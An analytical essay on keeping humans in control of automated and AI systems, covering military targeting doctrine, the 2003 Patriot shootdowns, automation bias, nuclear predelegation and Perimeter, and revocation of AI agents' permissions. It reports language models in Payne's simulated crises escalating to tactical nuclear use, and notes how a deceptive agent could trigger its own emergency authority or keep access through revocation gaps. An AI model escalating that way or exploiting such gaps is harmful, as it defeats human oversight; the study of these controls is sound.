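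### When the machine is faster than its supervisor

The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg News reviewed the document in June, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon foresees moving from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

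This forecast does not authorise any weapon. The chapter also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Oktenli concludes that a supervisor slower than the machine has no authority over it. If a system can fire, and the missile can hit, before its supervisor understands what is happening, the supervisor's right to object has no effect on the outcome.

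How long an action stays reversible matters more than how fast the machine acts. A person who needs time *h* to notice a problem, judge it and get a command through can still prevent the harm if *h* is less than *r*, the time until nobody can undo the action. Suppose the commander has installed a relay that gives the last megawatt to the radar at once, because the radar has no batteries and the hospital has ten minutes' worth. The relay acts in a fraction of a second. The engineer may need five minutes to phone the surgeons and the commander, but still decides whether the hospital loses power, because its batteries last longer than that. Designers can often preserve a person's authority by choosing a first step that the person has time to reverse.

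They cannot do so when a missile is on its way. Waiting is also irreversible in that case, and no pause suits both possible answers. Oktenli seems right about supervision in such cases, and people can exercise authority only through earlier decisions about where the system may operate, for how long and against what.

The argument from speed is therefore strongest for defence against incoming weapons, which the directive already exempts from senior review if an operator supervises it. It is much weaker for attacks on buildings, which do not move. Mobile missile launchers are the hard case, because an attacker may have only minutes before they move.

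Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for binding international rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. The rules would restrict other autonomous weapons to certain types of target, limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require supervision that allows people to intervene in time. The US directive also limits duration and area. The main differences are that the Red Cross's rules would be law and would ban autonomous anti-personnel weapons even if they were accurate.

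Nearly 100 countries pressed for quick and binding rules before a UN weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Washington proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding instrument. The conference's 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, using that word because some rejected "negotiate". All of them must consent to the instrument, which may not create any legal obligations.

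Supporters of flexible standards also have a serious argument. Requiring approval of every shot would make a ship's missile defences nearly useless, but a rule loose enough for missile defence would permit too much in a city. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, said it was designed to adapt. He said he was not very worried about further changes because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thinks Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

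Outsiders can hardly ever show that someone has broken a flexible standard. "Appropriate" judgment could mean a lawyer's hour-long review or a lieutenant's glance at a screen. Fixed limits for each kind of use would make violations easier to show. For example, weapons that operate near civilians could have a maximum time and area, with a separate rule for missile defence at sea.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

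Human supervision did not prevent the US Army's Patriot air-defence system from shooting down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The next day, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it, damaging the radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

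In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry on the Tornado. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

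The crew had about one minute to decide. Their own communications equipment had not arrived, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by voice radio through another battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. They fired, and the board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

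In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had taught operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

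A hypothetical example shows why trust became dangerous. Suppose a system tracks 10 missiles and 9,990 friendly aircraft, and misclassifies one object in a thousand. It will correctly label nearly all the missiles, but it will also label about 10 aircraft as missiles. About half of its warnings are then false, although it is right 99.9% of the time. An operator who sees only the word "missile" cannot tell whether a warning is true. Under a heavy missile attack, almost all of the same system's warnings would be correct.

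In the Tornado case, people made the decision to fire, but nearly all their evidence came from the machine they were supposed to check.

### Approval and informed approval

To give informed approval, a person needs some evidence from outside the system making the request, enough time and training to weigh it, and a real option to refuse. The Patriot crew had no independent evidence and very little time. They could have refused, but the system had indicated that a missile was coming straight at them.

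Evidence can also be wrong before any machine uses it. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck a school in the city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the target data, apparently out of date, listed the school as a military facility. This does not show that AI caused the error. But an officer who checks a proposed target against the same record will not catch the mistake, whether a person or a program proposed the target.

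Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when they have reason to doubt it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested it in a simulation. Volunteers judged whether briefly shown images marked enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to launch a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were civilians judging unclear images in a laboratory, so the size of the effect may differ for trained crews. But the study does show that a second opinion can make decisions worse when people cannot tell how good it is.

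Automation bias varies with people's experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting of AI without making them better at catching its errors.

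Better information helps, but in the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the history still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. This suggests testing the base's duty engineer with occasional false requests, such as one to open a hospital breaker for a repair nobody has scheduled. If the engineer approves most of them, requiring approval does little to protect the hospital.

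Testing may make an engineer who expects tricks hesitate over a genuine emergency. The base could reduce this risk by testing only with requests that can wait. It could also require the engineer to confirm a repair with the hospital by phone, because the agent does not control that source of evidence.

### Powers that officials may not pass on

Under an older rule for civil authorities, an official who is given a power by statute may not normally delegate it unless the statute allows it. In the delegation notation used earlier, the number of further hops N is zero. The legislature chose who should decide and who should answer for the result, and the official has no right to change that choice.

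In Britain, under the *Carltona* case of 1943, civil servants can usually act in a minister's name, partly because ministers have too many decisions to take themselves and partly because they still answer to Parliament for what civil servants do. But ministers must exercise some powers personally. In 1973 the British government detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, under an order that a junior minister had considered. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider the order personally, so it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

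In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a US federal appeals court held that agency officials may generally delegate decisions to their subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. An agency may take facts and advice from outsiders if it makes the final decision itself. Neither this case nor *Carltona* was about AI, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a vendor's system as a tool, a subordinate or an outsider. If staff approve whatever the system recommends, it becomes hard for the agency to argue that the system only gives advice.

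An Australian case shows that requiring a human decision can hurt the citizen it seems to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed more than A$1 million, including interest. An official entered details into a computer template and did not check the resulting letter before it went out. The letter offered to accept about A$839,000 by a set date and described this sum as including the interest. The taxpayer paid on time, but the tax office then demanded the remaining interest and said the letter had been a mistake.

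Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but nobody had decided to cancel the interest, so the office was not bound. Justice Kerr dissented, writing that automated systems increasingly make decisions without a human mental process and that the legal concept of a decision has to change to reflect this.

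The majority's rule keeps officials from losing their power to a faulty template. But it also lets an agency disown a machine's mistake after someone has relied on it. And if a computer wrongly refuses a benefit, the applicant may have difficulty challenging a "decision" that legally does not exist.

Legislatures can give automated decisions legal force. Australia's social security law lets the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats them as decisions of the department's head. Applicants are bound by these decisions and can challenge them, even though a person may not have considered the case. This is probably acceptable for routine calculations, provided a person can review the result quickly. It is a poor basis for decisions that depend on whether an applicant is telling the truth or has a good excuse.

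The US Department of Homeland Security's Directive 139-08 bans relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a 2026 revision kept the ban but let the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must consult the relevant officials and document the reasons, and cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy.

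Even without a waiver, the word "solely" makes the ban narrow. An officer who spends two seconds approving each arrest that a system recommends has arguably added a human decision. The EU's data protection regulation raises the same problem because it restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if a bank draws strongly on it in refusing a loan. That test depends on how much the score influences the result, so it comes closer to distinguishing informed approval from mere approval.

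The revised Homeland Security directive also requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on civil rights or access to government services. An officer may therefore use AI output as the main reason for an arrest, under oversight, as long as it is not the only reason.

The waiver matters most where no other law imposes the same limit. Police still need probable cause for an arrest, whatever the chief AI officer waives. When an AI system rejects someone's benefits application, that person may have less protection, particularly if nobody tells them that the department has granted a waiver.

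## Authority granted in advance: nuclear command

When only one person may make a decision, nobody can make it if that person is unreachable. Suppose the naval base is down to one generator, the relay has sent the generator's megawatt to the radar, and the hospital has ten minutes of battery power. The duty engineer does not answer the phone. The commander could have prepared for this with a standing order that allows the agent to move the megawatt to the hospital if the engineer still has not answered after the hospital has been on batteries for eight minutes.

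This is predelegation, or granting authority in advance for use if stated conditions arise. In ordinary delegation, such as the agent's daily fuel orders, the commander can watch how the agent uses its authority and correct mistakes. In predelegation, the commander decides before knowing the facts, and may be asleep, cut off or dead when the agent acts. The agent also has to judge whether the conditions have been met. The engineer's silence might mean only that the message never arrived. And since the agent sends the message, a faulty or deceptive agent could bring about the condition itself.

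Governments have faced this problem most seriously with nuclear weapons, because an enemy's first missiles could kill the only person authorized to order a response.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the right person orders their use and never work otherwise. Most measures that help with one of these goals make the other harder to achieve.

Suppose a weapon needs a code from the capital, and in wartime the code has a 95% chance of reaching any given base. On average, one base in 20 will be unable to use its weapons. Keeping the codes in a safe at each base avoids this problem, but a thief who opens the safe can then use the weapons too. Requiring a second officer to agree protects against a rogue first officer, but it also means that either officer's death or refusal can block a lawful order. Predelegation, which authorizes commanders in advance to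 use the weapons, helps ensure that the weapons can always be used when needed, but makes it harder to ensure that they are never used when they shouldn't be.

### Eisenhower's instructions

American policy in the 1950s left the president to decide what to authorise in advance, according to The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*. In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower approved advance instructions for air defence over the United States. Broader instructions followed in late 1959, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) showed. Burr (2001) published much of their text after a long effort to have it declassified. The commanders given this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

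The instructions set several conditions:

- There had to be a major attack, such as a nuclear attack on the United States or a large assault on major US forces abroad.
- The commander had to lack the time or the means to consult higher authority. For a nuclear attack on the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* refers to an attack confirmed by set procedures and to a loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs.
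- The authority was "effective only until it is possible" to reach the president or a successor.

A February 1957 draft also limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president at once, according to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*.

These conditions still left much to the commander's judgment. Burr points out that, for forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it fit his view of deterrence.

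President Eisenhower went over the drafts himself so that nobody would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". In June 1958 he objected that delegating this authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

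The limits on this authority may not have worked. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied command arrangements in the Pacific at the time, later reported that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed similar authority to his own subordinates. Ellsberg also found that communications between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of every day. Requiring a loss of contact before officers could use the authority therefore gave little protection, and safety depended almost entirely on whether an officer correctly judged that a major attack had begun.

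### Locks and second people

The United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some with allied forces. Kennedy administration officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive, and Kennedy halted further deployments to allies until there were plans for locks. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American units.

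The lock, called a permissive action link, is a switch that keeps a crew from arming the weapon without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and five attempts, for example, a thief has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code. With unlimited attempts, the thief would eventually find it.

Before the locks were introduced, a crew without authority to fire could often do so anyway. The locks narrowed the gap between what a crew could do and what it was authorized to do. The Joint Chiefs objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The developers dropped an earlier name for the lock because it sounded too restrictive.

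Predelegation continued even after weapons had locks. Documents suggest that Kennedy and Johnson kept Eisenhower's instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. But a commander with advance authority still cannot use a locked weapon without the code, so someone must also provide the code beforehand. For decades the US Navy left such locks off its submarine missiles because a submerged crew might never receive a code.

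The two-person rule is meant to stop misuse by someone who has the code, which a lock cannot prevent. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach. The rule applies to the people who carry out a launch order, but the US president can give that order without anyone else's agreement.

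All these checks have to work before launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to warn manned forces that they "may be recalled" before reaching their targets. A bomber that takes hours to arrive gives a president time to cancel a commander's mistake, while an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Eisenhower's rule that authority lapsed once contact returned was therefore much more useful for bombers than for missiles.

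### What Perimeter is known to do

The Soviet Union also feared an attack that would kill its leaders before they could respond. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes its solution, which used two separate commands. In peacetime, the launch systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a warning, the leaders would confer and could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not give that order alone. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

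Perimeter was a backup in case the leaders died before they could give the launch order. It used missiles that could send the order directly to the silos, bypassing the rest of the chain of command. The preliminary command authorized a reserve command post to use Perimeter, but only if the post confirmed that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

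IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* goes further and describes a timer. If the links to the General Staff still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system would shut down. If the links had failed, launch authority would pass to the crew on duty in a bunker. *The Dead Hand* (2009), a blog post, reports that interviews with former Soviet officials raise the possibility of a fully automatic system, but also show doubts about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

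According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it had too little support among the leaders and never operated. Documents from the time are better evidence than later recollections, although the Soviet record is incomplete. How much freedom the crew would have had is still unknown.

### When nobody can refuse

The automatic mode would have changed one feature of predelegation that both countries had kept.

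| | Eisenhower's instructions | Perimeter with a crew | Automatic Perimeter, never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the grant is active | all the time | after the preliminary command | after leaders switch it on |
| Conditions for launch | major attack, no chance to consult | nuclear explosions, leaders and General Staff post lost | same as with a crew |
| Who judges the conditions | commander | crew, using sensors | sensors and a program |
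| Who can still refuse | commander | crew | nobody |

A commander with authority to launch can decide not to, whereas an automatic system launches whenever its sensors indicate that its launch conditions are met, including in cases its designers never imagined.

Podvig describes a fault in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. The officers at all but one recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. Automatic systems would probably all have carried it out. But the same doubt could have led those officers to ignore a genuine order, which a nuclear command system must always carry out.

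The most famous case is the false alarm of 26 September 1983. A computer at the Soviet satellite warning centre reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. The crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, especially one with so few missiles. He also knew that the system had entered formal service only nine months earlier and had given false alarms before. Investigators reportedly found that its software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

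Podvig thinks the usual story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war somewhat exaggerates the danger, because higher command centres would probably have recognised the mistake without him. Even if they had believed the alarm, they would at most have sent the preliminary command.

An automatic system that launched on satellite warning alone would have started a war that night. One with Perimeter's conditions would not have, because no nuclear weapon had exploded. Strict launch conditions can therefore provide much of the protection that people credit to Petrov. Programmers could even have included his reasoning that a real attack would involve more missiles.

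But they would have had to think of it beforehand, and Petrov also doubted the system that raised the alarm. Strict conditions would be harder to apply if a Soviet warhead exploded by accident and the blast cut the reserve post's links to Moscow. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate even for a single nuclear explosion, presumably taking it for an accident. A crew in the bunker could reason the same way. An automatic system would need an exception written into it, and an exception for single explosions might not cover two.

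### The case for automatic retaliation

Automatic retaliation could make leaders less hasty. A leader who expects the first enemy missiles to destroy the chain of command has only minutes to decide, and may start a war by mistake by launching on a false warning for fear of losing the ability to respond. If retaliation will follow even if the leadership is destroyed, the leader can wait for proof. An enemy also gains less from killing the leadership. Soviet officials who discussed the automatic mode considered switching it on in a "threatening period" and telling the adversary, presumably to discourage such an attack.

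This is a good argument for assured retaliation but a weaker one for removing the crew, because the Soviet Union achieved assured retaliation without the automatic mode. According to Podvig, Soviet forces were not under "use them or lose them" pressure, because planners expected enough weapons to survive. One document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

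Removing the crew strengthens deterrence only by eliminating the chance that the crew refuses to launch. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit from a surprise attack but lose 100 if the victim retaliates. If *p* is the chance of retaliation, the attacker's expected gain is 1 − 100*p*, so the attack is worthwhile only if *p* is below 1%. With a crew that would launch nine times out of ten, the expected gain is −89, and with an automatic system it is −99. That difference is unlikely to change the attacker's decision, and automation removes the crew's chance to catch a false alarm.

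Real attackers may not calculate this way. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because people have less control. An automatic system can also deter only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet Union did not try to explain even its ordinary command procedures to the United States.

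### What governments have promised

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement covers the decision itself but does not mention warning systems, advice to leaders or the steps that carry out a decision.

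American law covers some of those later steps. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence act for fiscal 2025, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also supports using AI to secure communications and early-warning networks, to plan, and to model how weapons work. The section sets no penalties. The Senate's proposed ban on letting AI decide to launch would be firmer if it became law.

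The UN General Assembly has gone further on paper. Its first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, dealt with the subject in general, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. A year later it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covers the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, not only the final decision to use them. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" until the weapons are eliminated.

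General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, however. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

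In December 2026, 75 countries at a review conference for the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

Neither the Lima statement nor the American law keeps AI out of the analysis that reaches a president. A system could classify a satellite signal as an attack, or rank the possible responses, without violating either.

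### Language models in simulated crises

Payne's experiment gives some idea of how language models reason about escalation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw them described in words, but Payne scored them on a scale where 125 means nuclear signalling, 450 means tactical nuclear use and 1,000 means all-out war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that raised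 them by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it lost all four matches against other models, and its median peak was 175. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak was 900. In one of these, it chose a nuclear campaign scored at 725 and described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. In the main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to accidents, but in some footnotes he says the model chose them. Gemini chose all-out war once.

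These figures do not show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. The rules give territory to the side that escalates further, so a restrained player tends to lose. There were few games, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes the effects of deadline and scenario hard to separate. Newer models have since replaced all three. No people played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne also writes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions.

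The effect of deadlines matters for predelegation because people mostly grant authority in advance for situations where time is short. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Before giving an agent emergency authority, a principal should test it under the time pressure it would face in an emergency. At the naval base, the test should simulate an engineer who does not answer and a hospital with two minutes of battery power left.

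## Revocation: taking authority back in time

Suppose the commander of the naval base has given the agent advance authority to move the last megawatt from the radar to the hospital. The commander then learns that an attack is likely, and at noon signs an order cancelling that authority. From noon the agent has no right to switch off the radar, but its credential will keep working on the radar's breakers until the controllers in the switch room stop accepting it.

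Revocation has to withdraw both the agent's authority and the permissions that let it act on that authority. A signature is enough to withdraw the authority. To withdraw the permissions, the commander has to send a revocation notice to every device that accepts them, and until the notice reaches a device, the agent can still use that device without authority.

### Kinds of revocation

Revocations differ in four main ways.

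| | One choice | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | immediate: controllers refuse the agent's next command | delayed: the agent finishes its current job |
| Extent | whole: the agent loses every breaker | partial: it loses only the radar breakers |
| Duration | temporary: until the engineer has checked the agent | permanent |
| Cascade | only the agent loses the permission | its helpers lose it too |

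A security control from NIST, the US standards agency, reproduced on myctrl.tools, lets each organisation decide when a revocation takes effect. For example, if an administrator removes someone from a group, that person may keep access to a file until they next try to open it. Delaying revocation can be safer. An agent halfway through swapping one generator for another should probably finish, because the base is short of power until it does.

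Surapani and colleagues recommend separate states for suspended and retired agents, and keeping the records of both so that investigators can still tell who did what. Some of their reasons to revoke authority, such as a finished task or a new model, cast no suspicion on the agent, while others, such as an unusual pattern of calls, may or may not be signs of an attack. Suspension suits these doubtful cases because a mistake is easy to reverse.

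Cascades get complicated when an agent has the same permission from two sources. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014) describes a classification by Hagström and colleagues that distinguishes weak from strong revocation. A weak revocation removes only the revoker's own grant. A strong one also removes grants from others whose right to delegate depends on the revoker. If an attacker has taken over the maintenance agent, the commander needs a strong revocation, since a weak one would leave the attacker with any permission the agent got from someone else.

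The same classification distinguishes deleting a grant from adding a prohibition that makes the grant inactive. After a deletion, another holder can grant the permission again. A prohibition can prevent this if the system lets prohibitions override grants. Lifting the prohibition restores the old permission, so prohibitions are a natural way to suspend an agent.

### Who keeps access after a cascade

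Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, worked out an exact rule for cascades. They designed it for System R, an IBM database whose users could share their tables and let others share them further. Revoking a grant has to leave everything as if the grant had never happened. If users made the grants G₁, …, Gₙ in that order and someone revokes Gᵢ, the result must match what the sequence

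G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₊₁, …, Gₙ

would have produced.

Here is one day's grants at the base. They all concern permission to read the barracks meters, and every recipient may pass it on.

| Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | commander | power agent and duty engineer |
| 10:00 | power agent | maintenance agent |
| 12:00 | maintenance agent | testing agent |
| 14:00 | duty engineer | maintenance agent |

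At 15:00 the power agent revokes its grant of 10:00. Applying the rule means striking out that line and replaying the day. At 12:00 the maintenance agent now has no permission to pass on, so the testing agent gets none. At 14:00 the maintenance agent gets the permission from the duty engineer, so it can still read the meters after the revocation, but the testing agent cannot.

System R gets the same result without a replay because it stores a time with each grant. It finds the maintenance agent's earliest remaining grant, from 14:00, and revokes everything the agent passed on before then. It repeats this for each recipient that loses a grant.

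Comparing grant times also stops two agents from keeping a permission only because each granted it to the other. Suppose the duty engineer granted nothing, but the testing agent granted the permission back to the maintenance agent at 13:00. Under a simpler rule that lets an agent keep any permission somebody else has also granted, the maintenance agent would keep its access because of the testing agent, whose own access came from the maintenance agent. When times are compared, the earliest remaining grant to the maintenance agent is from 13:00, so the grant it made at 12:00 is revoked. The testing agent then loses its access, so its 13:00 grant is revoked and the maintenance agent loses access too.

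The outcome can depend on the timing of grants. If the engineer had made the second grant at 11:00 instead of 14:00, the testing agent would have kept its access. The power agent cannot predict this, because it cannot see what others have granted. Griffiths and Wade therefore let a grantor attach a label, such as "rewiring job". When the grantor revokes a labelled grant, the revocation also removes everything the recipient passed on under that label, unless the recipient has the same labelled grant from an independent source. According to *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a 2005 set of Purdue University lecture slides, database systems were still using essentially the same mechanism.

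Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for AI agents that ignores the order of the grants. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one unbroken path of delegations leads to it from a trusted source, such as the commander. If *G* is the graph of delegations and *e* is the one that somebody revokes, the agents that lose access are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

meaning those that a path reached before the revocation and that none reaches afterwards. In the example, the path from the commander through the duty engineer and the maintenance agent to the testing agent is intact. Nobody loses access.

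VERA's approach seems better for work in progress. Under the 1976 rule, the revocation would interrupt the job without protecting anything, because the maintenance agent could restore the testing agent's access a minute later. The argument for the older rule is that VERA makes the duty engineer the source of the testing agent's access without any decision by the engineer, who may never have heard of that agent.

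Liu and colleagues focus mainly on two cruder methods. One revokes access for the recipient and every agent below it, including shared agents that other people still need. In randomly generated networks of 100 agents, this method cut off an average of about 6 agents that should have kept access, and in networks of 2,000, up to about 80. The other method stops at the boundary of the revoker's organisation. If the maintenance agent had passed its access to an agent run by the generator's manufacturer, the base's system might not detect that agent, which would then keep its access.

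VERA was also tested on 500 replayed runs of software in which agents delegate to each other. The runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input, and in 13 of these at least one agent was shared, meaning it had more than one delegator. VERA preserved access in all 320 cases where the simple cascade would have removed it from a shared agent that still had another valid source of authority. The runs are evidence that shared agents occur in such software, but no real permissions were revoked.

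Simultaneous revocations can fail if the software works out the effect of each one separately. Suppose the power agent and the duty engineer both revoke their grants to the maintenance agent at 15:00. Removing either grant alone leaves the other, so each calculation shows that nobody loses access. The software then revokes nothing, although no valid path is left. To prevent this, it has to remove both delegations from the graph before it looks for paths.

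VERA's rule is wrong for some purposes. If an attacker controls the maintenance agent, its second source of access should be revoked too. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking the whole agent is the right response to a stolen key. The rule also does not cover permissions that need two approvals. If the agent may open a hospital breaker only with the consent of both the commander and the engineer, losing either consent must end the permission.

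### Getting the news to the breaker

VERA determines who should lose access, and other software delivers that decision. The oldest method is a revocation list. The issuer publishes the serial numbers of cancelled credentials, and a breaker controller checks the credential against the list before it executes a command.

Checking for revocation before every command gives the fastest revocation, but each command then has to wait for the network. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that checking a whole chain of delegations takes longer the deeper the chain goes. The alternative is to check at intervals and rely on the last answer in between. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured the delay for a program that sits between agents and cloud services and checks for revocations every 5 seconds. The program took at most 5.2 seconds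 to start refusing a revoked agent's requests, and 2.6 on average. The average is about what one would expect, since a revocation arrives on average halfway between two checks.

A revocation list works only if the controller can get it. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) notes that nobody can cancel valid tokens while the revoking office is out of service. The broker avoids this by refusing all requests once the last answer it received is too old, and it did so in all 1,000 tests when researchers cut it off. But a broken link then stops legitimate work too.

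Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, described a way to revoke permissions by granting access through an intermediary instead of directly. The method needs neither a list nor an expiry date. Redell was working on systems whose programs could freely copy and pass on their permissions, so nobody could later find all the copies. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use this method to refute the common belief that such permissions are irrevocable.

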